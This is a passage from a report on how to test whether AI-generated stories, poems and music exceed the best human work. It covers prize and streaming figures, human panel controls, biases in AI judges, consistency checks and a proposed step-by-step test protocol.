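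Organizers sometimes act on weaker evidence. A poetry competition for migrant workers in Singapore announced eight winners in 2024, then withdrew the whole list after deciding that three winning entries were AI-generated. Its review relied partly on two online detectors.

AI's wins are hard to count accurately because some winners have probably used AI without saying so, and some people accused of using it wrote every word themselves. A prize can reduce both errors by asking entrants to declare their AI use and keep their drafts from the start. The Caine Prize will require declarations from 2027, though these depend on entrants being honest.

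### More entries, more chances

AI also changes how many works compete. The Japanese publisher Hayakawa received 1,012 entries for its science fiction contest in 2026, compared with about 400 in a normal year, according to the Korean site iNews24 (2026), which relayed a Nikkei report. A staff member estimated that at least two or three entries in ten used generative AI. If AI accounted for the whole increase, the share would be about six in ten, so either the estimate is low or the contest also attracted more human writers. Entries to three other Japanese prizes rose by 30 to 60 per cent. Nikkei's own article, reprinted by Kobe Shimbun (2026), warns that the extra work may threaten the survival of open contests for new writers.

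The more AI stories people enter for prizes, the more will win, even if the stories are no better than before. If each story had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, someone who entered 700 would have about an even chance of at least one win. If one did win, counting only winners would make AI look formidable, even though the other 699 stories had lost.

Organizers could make prizes far more informative by publishing how many AI-assisted entries reached each stage of judging, grouped by how much of the text AI wrote. If the Hoshi award's organizers had published these figures for a longlist of 100 stories instead of for four winners, readers could much more easily tell a real advantage from luck.

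### What people stream and buy

Music has the clearest market figures. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks accounted for 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85 per cent were still fraudulent and AI tracks had 2 per cent of all streams, real listeners playing AI tracks would account for only 0.3 per cent of all streams.

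The low share partly reflects Deezer's policy. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so far fewer people hear them by chance, and the people who do hear them know they are AI-generated. The low share therefore may not contradict the blind test in which listeners preferred clips by Suno to recordings by independent artists.

Comparing half of uploads with 2 per cent of streams also exaggerates AI's failure, because people mostly listen to older uploads. If only a fifth of streams went to recent uploads, AI's 2 per cent would be a tenth of the listening to new music. That is still much less than half, but most new human tracks also attract hardly any listeners, and a few stars account for much of the other nine-tenths.

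Volume can distort the figures in the other direction, by giving AI a large share of streams even when each AI track gets few plays. If 1,000 human tracks have 1,000 plays each and 50,000 AI tracks have 30 plays each, AI has 60 per cent of the streams, but each human track has about 33 times as many plays as each AI track.

Fraudulent streams are not evidence that anyone liked the music or even heard it. Streaming services pay royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can make money by uploading tracks and having software play them. AI makes this easier because the fraudster can generate thousands of tracks cheaply and spread the plays across them, so that no single track looks suspiciously popular.

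There seems to be no comparable public count for books. In September 2023 Amazon began requiring people who self-publish through Kindle to tell the company when a book contains AI-generated text, but it did not require them to tell readers. Without labels, nobody outside Amazon can easily work out what share of books or sales involves AI. Amazon also limited self-publishers to three new titles a day, which suggests that volume was already a problem. The AlphaPolis novel might have given an unusually clear sales figure, but its publisher cancelled it.

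Even good sales figures would be hard to interpret. Wan and Chen's system generated a novel for about $1.32, so a seller could charge 99 cents and cover that cost with a few copies. If it outsold a $15 novel, readers might have chosen it for its price. Promotion also affects sales, and a prize is one of the strongest forms of promotion. Blick reports that Laurent Mauvignier's *La Maison vide* has become a major bookshop success since it won the Goncourt in 2025, and some of its buyers must have chosen it because of the prize.

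A streaming service could run a much better test. It could randomly assign new AI tracks and new tracks by little-known musicians to the same playlist positions, without labels, and tell listeners about the experiment afterwards. Price and promotion would then be equal. The service could remove suspected bots, then count how often people finished a track, saved it, or came back to it a month later. A subscription library could do the same with novels and record the page on which each reader gave up.

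## How could a test detect work better than the best human work?

People could accept that Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion without understanding its moves, because the rules of chess determine who wins. Mathematicians can likewise trust a proof that is too long to read if a program has verified every logical step. No comparable rule or program exists for poems, so people can only ask judges, who may fail to recognize work that is better than anything they know.

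Even in chess, people rely heavily on the results of games to judge superhuman play. Anyone can measure a superhuman program's strength by having it play games, but *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people cannot determine which of its individual moves are mistakes. The paper describes a position from a master-level game in which Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After the move Leela recommended, its estimate fell to zero. A story has no final result like a win or a loss, so judging one is like assessing a single chess move without seeing how the game ends.

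### What a panel's verdict is worth

Suppose a panel reads pairs of unsigned stories, one acclaimed and one merely competent, and prefers the acclaimed story only 55 per cent of the time. The panel would get this result if it recognized the better story in one pair out of ten and guessed in the other nine. Assume for now that the acclaimed stories really are better. What could we learn if the same panel compared AI stories with the acclaimed ones?

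The formula that converts strengths into win rates for music clips also works here. A panel that prefers the acclaimed story 55 per cent of the time gives a gap in strength of log(55/45), or 0.20. A sharper panel that prefers it 80 per cent of the time gives a gap of 1.39. The AI stories may also be easier to read. If ease alone would win 60 per cent of choices between equally good stories, it adds 0.41 to the AI's strength. The table gives the AI's win rate against the acclaimed stories.

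| How good the AI stories really are | 55% panel | 55% panel, AI easier to read | 80% panel | 80% panel, AI easier to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the competent stories | 45% | 55% | 20% | 27% |
| As good as the acclaimed stories | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| As far above the acclaimed stories as those are above the competent ones | 55% | 65% | 80% | 86% |

If the weaker panel chooses the AI 55 per cent of the time, the AI may have surpassed acclaimed writers, or it may be merely competent and easy to read. Recruiting more judges would make the 55 per cent figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The sharper panel would choose the AI 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But a result of 60 per cent would be ambiguous even with the sharper panel, because it could come from either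 a small real advantage or ease of reading.

A panel that can tell acclaimed work from competent work may still be unable to recognize anything better than acclaimed work. Testers can check for this limit by having the panel compare human work at several levels. If judges prefer competent stories to weak ones 90 per cent of the time, acclaimed stories to competent ones 75 per cent, and the greatest stories to acclaimed ones 52 per cent, they can barely tell the top two levels apart. They could certify that an AI had reached the acclaimed level, but not that it had gone further.

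This limit is probably less strict for some kinds of improvement than for others. People can often recognize quality they could not produce, as most readers do when they enjoy witty dialogue in a novel. If an AI wrote funnier dialogue than any person, readers would probably notice. They would have more trouble recognizing unfamiliar merits, since they might not know what to look for.

### Have blind judges passed such a control?

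As a control, the panel should first have to distinguish acclaimed human work from competent human work. A few people have tried something similar, mostly to embarrass critics or publishers.

The largest attempt is an online quiz reported in *Scientific evaluation of Charles Dickens* (Simkin, 2009). It had 12 short passages, each by Dickens or by Edward Bulwer-Lytton, a Victorian novelist who now has an annual bad-writing contest named after him. The 9,461 people who took the quiz identified the author correctly 48.2 per cent of the time. The 602 among them who took it from universities in English-speaking countries did no better.

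People did notice a difference between the passages, because 37 got every answer right and 38 got every answer wrong, while guessing would produce about two of each. As Simkin suggests, some of them could tell which passages belonged together without knowing which group was by Dickens.

Simkin concludes that the two men's prose is of the same quality, but the quiz is weak evidence for this. It asked who wrote each passage, not which was better, although its title, "Great prose or not?", encouraged people to treat these as the same question. The quiz also used only twelve passages. The share of people attributing a passage to Dickens ranged from 36.5 to 74.3 per cent, and treating the passages as a sample gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy of about 42 to 55 per cent. Critics also objected that hardly anyone considers Bulwer-Lytton the worst writer of all time. Simkin (2013),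 in *Statistics against irritations*, replied that people ridicule Bulwer-Lytton for his prose style, which is what the quiz compared. If the critics are right and Bulwer-Lytton was competent, though, the quiz is closer to the control that AI tests need, and its readers did not reliably tell the two writers apart.

I. A. Richards ran another such control when he asked his students to judge unsigned poems, and they failed it too. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) reports that the students rated the famous poets lower than the unknown ones, and that only 5 per cent of the ratings of Longfellow's poem were positive.

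Professionals have failed as well. In 1975 Chuck Ross, a freelance writer, typed out 21 pages of Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which won the 1969 National Book Award, and sent them to four publishers under the name Erik Demos. Two years later he sent out the whole novel. According to Time's *Polish Joke*, altogether 14 publishers and 13 agents failed to recognize it and turned it down, including Random House, which had published it. Houghton Mifflin, which published other Kosinski novels, compared the manuscript to his work but complained that it "doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole".

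Some of these refusals were not judgments of quality. One agent did not read unsolicited fiction, another had no record of receiving the manuscript, and a third thought the book too fragmented and dreamlike to sell. Ross also had nothing to compare the refusals with. Publishers reject nearly everything that arrives unsolicited, so they could be good at recognizing quality and still reject *Steps*. Suppose each publisher or agent accepts one unsolicited novel in a thousand, but is twenty times as likely to accept one as good as *Steps*. Each would accept *Steps* one time in 50, and all 27 would still refuse it 58 per cent of the time.

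The Sunday Times repeated the trick in 2006 with the opening chapters of two novels that had won the Booker Prize in the 1970s, V. S. Naipaul's *In a Free State* and Stanley Middleton's *Holiday*. Twenty of the 21 replies were rejections, according to Quill and Quire's *Booker Prize-winning novels rejected*. Hensher (2006), in *Don't blame publishers for failing to pick the best*, was astonished that nobody recognized the Naipaul. But he noted that a firm may receive 50 manuscripts a day, and he thought the most junior person in the office had probably read most of the chapters.

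Doris Lessing's experiment is harder to interpret because nobody had established that the novel was good. She submitted *The Diary of a Good Neighbour* under the name Jane Somers. Ian Hamilton writes in the London Review of Books that Cape and Granada refused it and Michael Joseph published it in 1983, while *Alias Doris* (MacErlean, 1984) says that ten British publishers refused it. The acceptance may not have been blind, since the National Library of Scotland's *Doris Lessing's pen name 'Jane Somers'* reports that Michael Joseph and the American publisher Knopf knew about the experiment from the beginning. According to a New Yorker essay reposted by Beattie's Book Blog (2013), the reader who turned the book down for Cape was 23 and the youngest on the staff.

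Lessing took the rejections as proof that publishers care too much about names. Hamilton thought both Somers novels were weak, and was surprised that Somers had not had a rougher time. If they were weak, Cape's young reader was right to reject Somers.

Professionals who didn't know whose work they were reading have missed acclaimed work, but often they were reading in a hurry and looking for something to sell. None of these cases measures how well experts can tell acclaimed work from ordinary work when paid to read carefully. To find out, testers could give judges new translations of recent prize-winning stories from abroad, paired with ordinary published stories from the same countries by the same translators. Few judges would recognize the stories, and those who did could say so.

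Chakrabarty and Dhillon could easily have added a control by having their experts compare a little-known passage by each acclaimed author with a young writer's imitation. When the researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers, many said they could no longer confidently distinguish high-quality AI writing from human writing. The control would also have shown how well they could distinguish a famous author's work from a classmate's.

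Good judges could still score low on the control, because reputations may be partly due to luck. Simkin compares literary fame to scientific citation. He and a colleague estimated that scientists copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers' reference lists, so a paper can become famous because others have already cited it. If novelists gain acclaim in the same way, some acclaimed stories may be no better than competent ones.

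Testers can separate these explanations with a second control that does not depend on reputation. Judges compare a story with a copy that has been made worse, for example by weakening its ending. If judges reliably prefer the originals but don't prefer acclaimed stories to competent ones, the reputations are the more likely problem, and in that case there would be no agreed human scale for an AI to exceed.

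### Can assistance make judges sharper?

A critic could point out things that judges miss. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervising a model when the right answer is hard or impossible for people to obtain. Fluri and colleagues describe earlier methods in which people and capable models interact to reach answers that people can be confident in. In art, a critic or an AI could write a note explaining, for example, that the last stanza of a poem repeats the rhymes of the first in reverse order. Judges might never have noticed the pattern on their own, but they can easily check it once they've read the note.

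If notes point out a pattern in a poem, judges can check that the pattern exists, but not that it makes the poem better. Persuasive notes can also make a dull poem sound profound. To measure this effect, testers could use control pairs, each with an acclaimed story and a competent one, and supply equally long and enthusiastic notes for both. Suppose a panel prefers the acclaimed stories 55 per cent of the time without notes. If this rises to 70 per cent with notes, the notes have helped judges see differences. If ratings of both kinds of story rise but the preference stays at 55 per cent, the notes have persuaded judges without helping them tell the stories apart.

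Some notes should also contain false claims, such as a pattern of images that the work doesn't contain. Judges who accept these claims are trusting the note instead of reading the work. There seems to be no published test of this kind for fiction or poetry, so assisted judging is promising but unproven.

### What consistency checks can rule out

Fluri and colleagues propose another way to evaluate decisions that nobody can verify, which is to look for answers that cannot all be right. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the test cannot identify which.

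Researchers have found contradictory judgments even in superhuman chess programs. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling rights changes nothing about the game, but in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions, it changed the program Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a legal test, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 78 of 1,560 suspects, denying them bail but granting it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

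For creative work, testers would apply these checks to the judges. A judge who prefers story A to story B should still prefer it after reading B first, or when the characters have different but equally plausible names. No judge should prefer a copy with pages missing to the original. Some rules are less strict than in chess, because a reader may have good reasons to change their mind on a second reading.

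Consistency also limits how accurate a judge can be. If a judge sees the same pairs twice and makes the same choice in a share R of them, then

highest possible accuracy = 0.5 + √((R − 0.5) / 2),

where accuracy is the share of choices that go to the better work. A judge who repeats 58 per cent of their choices can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. (This assumes that judges have forgotten their first answers. If they remember them, R will be too high and the limit too generous.)

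A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for instance if it always chooses the longer story. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass every check and still be unreliable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small AI judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's. Consistency checks are therefore useful for excluding bad judges, but passing them doesn't prove that a judge is reliable.

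### Waiting for a later verdict

Works that win the same prize sometimes have very different reputations later. Naipaul's novel and Middleton's *Holiday* both won the Booker, but by 2006 Hensher considered Naipaul's one of his best and said Middleton's had been largely forgotten. The one agent he mentions as showing interest in 2006 preferred *Holiday*. Hensher also admitted that he had to take the quality of *Holiday* on trust, so its obscurity shows that people had stopped reading it, not that they had reread it and found it worse.

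Influence on later artists has similar problems as a measure. A writer has to be widely read to be widely imitated, and Simkin's argument about copying applies too. Artists who dislike AI might also refuse to borrow from a work once they knew AI had made it, while other AI systems might imitate it because it was in their training data. Thirty years is also a long time to wait for a result about a model that its developer may replace within months.

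Testers can use the record of which old works lasted to choose judges for new ones. They could take stories from magazines of the 1920s, some still in anthologies and others long forgotten, leave out any that the judges recognize, and see who picks the ones that lasted. Judges who do well have shown some sensitivity to whatever makes work last. That would be a better qualification for assessing new AI work than a degree or a job title, though the test might favour judges who like old-fashioned writing.

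### AI judges

An AI judge can process thousands of stories, and one day it might detect merits that people miss. At present, AI judges' ratings of creative quality often differ from people's, and some strongly favour machine prose.

The clearest recent evidence comes from Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They collected 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and an AI judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

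| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People saw little difference between the two groups of stories, except that they found the AI stories more authentic and elaborate. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity, so it could not have ranked one above another or recognized an exceptional one.

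The judge's scores for the human stories also matched people's scores poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since readers often disagree with one another too. Tutone and colleagues tested only one AI judge, an open-source model, so stronger models may do better.

An AI judge can reverse the experts' ranking. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human literature reviews first, but the AI judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the usual Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, this gap would mean that a human review wins about once in 280,000 comparisons. The reviews surveyed scientific papers, so the result may not apply to fiction, but an AI judge this biased would be useless for comparing human and machine work.

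AI judges do much better on narrow questions. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people assessed 100 samples for traits such as genre, tone and completeness. They agreed with one another 91.6 per cent of the time, and the AI judge agreed with them 89.9 per cent of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also cites a finding that strong AI judges matched more than 80 per cent of people's preferences in general chat tasks. AI judges can probably check whether a story is complete or follows its brief, but recognizing a masterpiece is a very different task.

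Before using small AI models as judges in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini ran a control to test whether each one preferred stories to copies with the words in random order. To pass, a model had to choose the original at least 80 per cent of the time, a threshold they set in advance. All seven models passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, the five that had been trained further after their initial training all failed, and one chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. That model may have taken "creative" to mean merely unusual.

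These were small models, and current leading ones would probably pass easily. As judges improve, testers could make the control harder by subtly weakening a story's ending instead of scrambling its words. They should use unpublished stories, because a model may know an acclaimed story and its reputation from its training data. They should also hide who wrote each story. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) found, as Haverals and Martin did, that the author label affects AI judges' evaluations.

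If developers select an AI judge because it agrees with people, it will tend to share their blind spots and so may not get past human limits. If it disagrees with people about which work is best, it may be detecting quality they miss, or it may just be biased toward machine prose. Passing many controls would make the first explanation more plausible, but people would still have to confirm at least some of its unusual verdicts by rereading the works alongside its explanations.

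### A full test, step by step

The following protocol is a synthesis made for this report, and its numbers are suggestions. It tests whether an AI writes better short stories than leading living authors, but most of it would also work for poems, pictures or songs.

1. State the claim before generating any work. It should name the model and version, the prompts or fine-tuning, the kind and length of work, and any human help.

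2. Choose human comparators who could plausibly be the best. Critics and editors from several countries nominate 30 living writers, who each write five stories for a good fee and without a tight deadline. The AI works from the same briefs, with the same word limits. A claim about the best stories ever written needs a second, weaker comparison with lesser-known stories by great writers, which experts are less likely to recognize.

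3. Use enough works. The design above gives 150 pairs. With three experts per pair, who agree as closely as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's did about fine-tuned writing, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent. Showing that the AI beats one particular writer 60 per cent of the time would also take about 150 stories by that writer, which is more than many writers publish in a lifetime. An 80 per cent win rate would take only about 15. The three writers who do best against the AI should therefore each write 15 more stories for a rematch.

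4. Give both sides the same chance to select their best work, with a fixed budget for the AI's drafts and an editor for both sides or for neither. Testers publish the number of drafts and keep the rejected ones.

5. Recruit two groups of judges and report their results separately. Expert judges should come from several countries and literary traditions, and none should have written for the test. Ordinary readers should receive the same hourly pay as the experts.

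6. Mix controls in with the real pairs. Judges read 40 pairs of acclaimed and competent human stories and 40 pairs of intact and damaged ones, without knowing which pairs are controls. A panel passes if it chooses the acclaimed story at least 70 per cent of the time and the intact one at least 90 per cent. If it fails, testers can report which stories it preferred but should not claim anything about quality.

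7. Record judges' guesses about authorship after each choice, to check for silent guessing, and ask whether they recognized the work or its author.

8. Test longer works and bodies of work separately. Judges read ten complete novels from each side, and sets of ten stories by the AI and by individual writers. Ten novels are too few to show a small advantage, but they can reveal a large one, or a failure that short stories hide.

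9. Have judges reread the stories a month later and choose again. For claims about quality, the second choice should count as the main result.

10. Publish the threshold before collecting any judgements. The AI passes if the expert panel passes its controls, the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's win rate among experts lies above 50 per cent on the second reading, and the AI also wins each of the three rematches by this standard. The interval has to allow for differences between stories as well as between judges. Success would support a claim about short stories only, unless the AI also passed the tests in step 8.

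Existing studies have taken several of these steps, though never all together.

| Step | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Haverals and Martin, who limited their claim to matching a style | A precise claim to surpass the best writers |
| Comparators | Lawrence, with four established fantasy novelists | A broad group of leading writers with time to do their best work |
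| Number of works | Chakrabarty and colleagues, with 150 prompted pairs | The same number against leading writers |
| Selection | Porter and Machery, who used ChatGPT's first five poems for each poet | An equal chance for both sides to select |
| Judge groups | Chakrabarty and colleagues, with experts and ordinary readers | Experts from several countries, and equal pay |
| Controls | *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, for AI judges | A human-against-human control for a human panel |
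| Guesses | Porter and Machery, who asked readers who wrote each poem | Guesses in a test against leading writers |
| Longer works | Wan and Chen, with AI judges | A blind test of whole novels with human readers |
| Second reading | None | All of it |
| Threshold | Todasco and Cesare, who fixed four outcomes in advance for a test of labels | A threshold for surpassing the best human work |

None of these studies tested whether its human judges could tell acclaimed human work from competent human work. That control would be the cheapest step to add, since researchers could run it with existing human stories and no AI. Rereading would cost more, but the New Yorker stories and AI stories that Chakrabarty's earlier team used already exist, so almost the only expense would be paying a new panel to read them twice.
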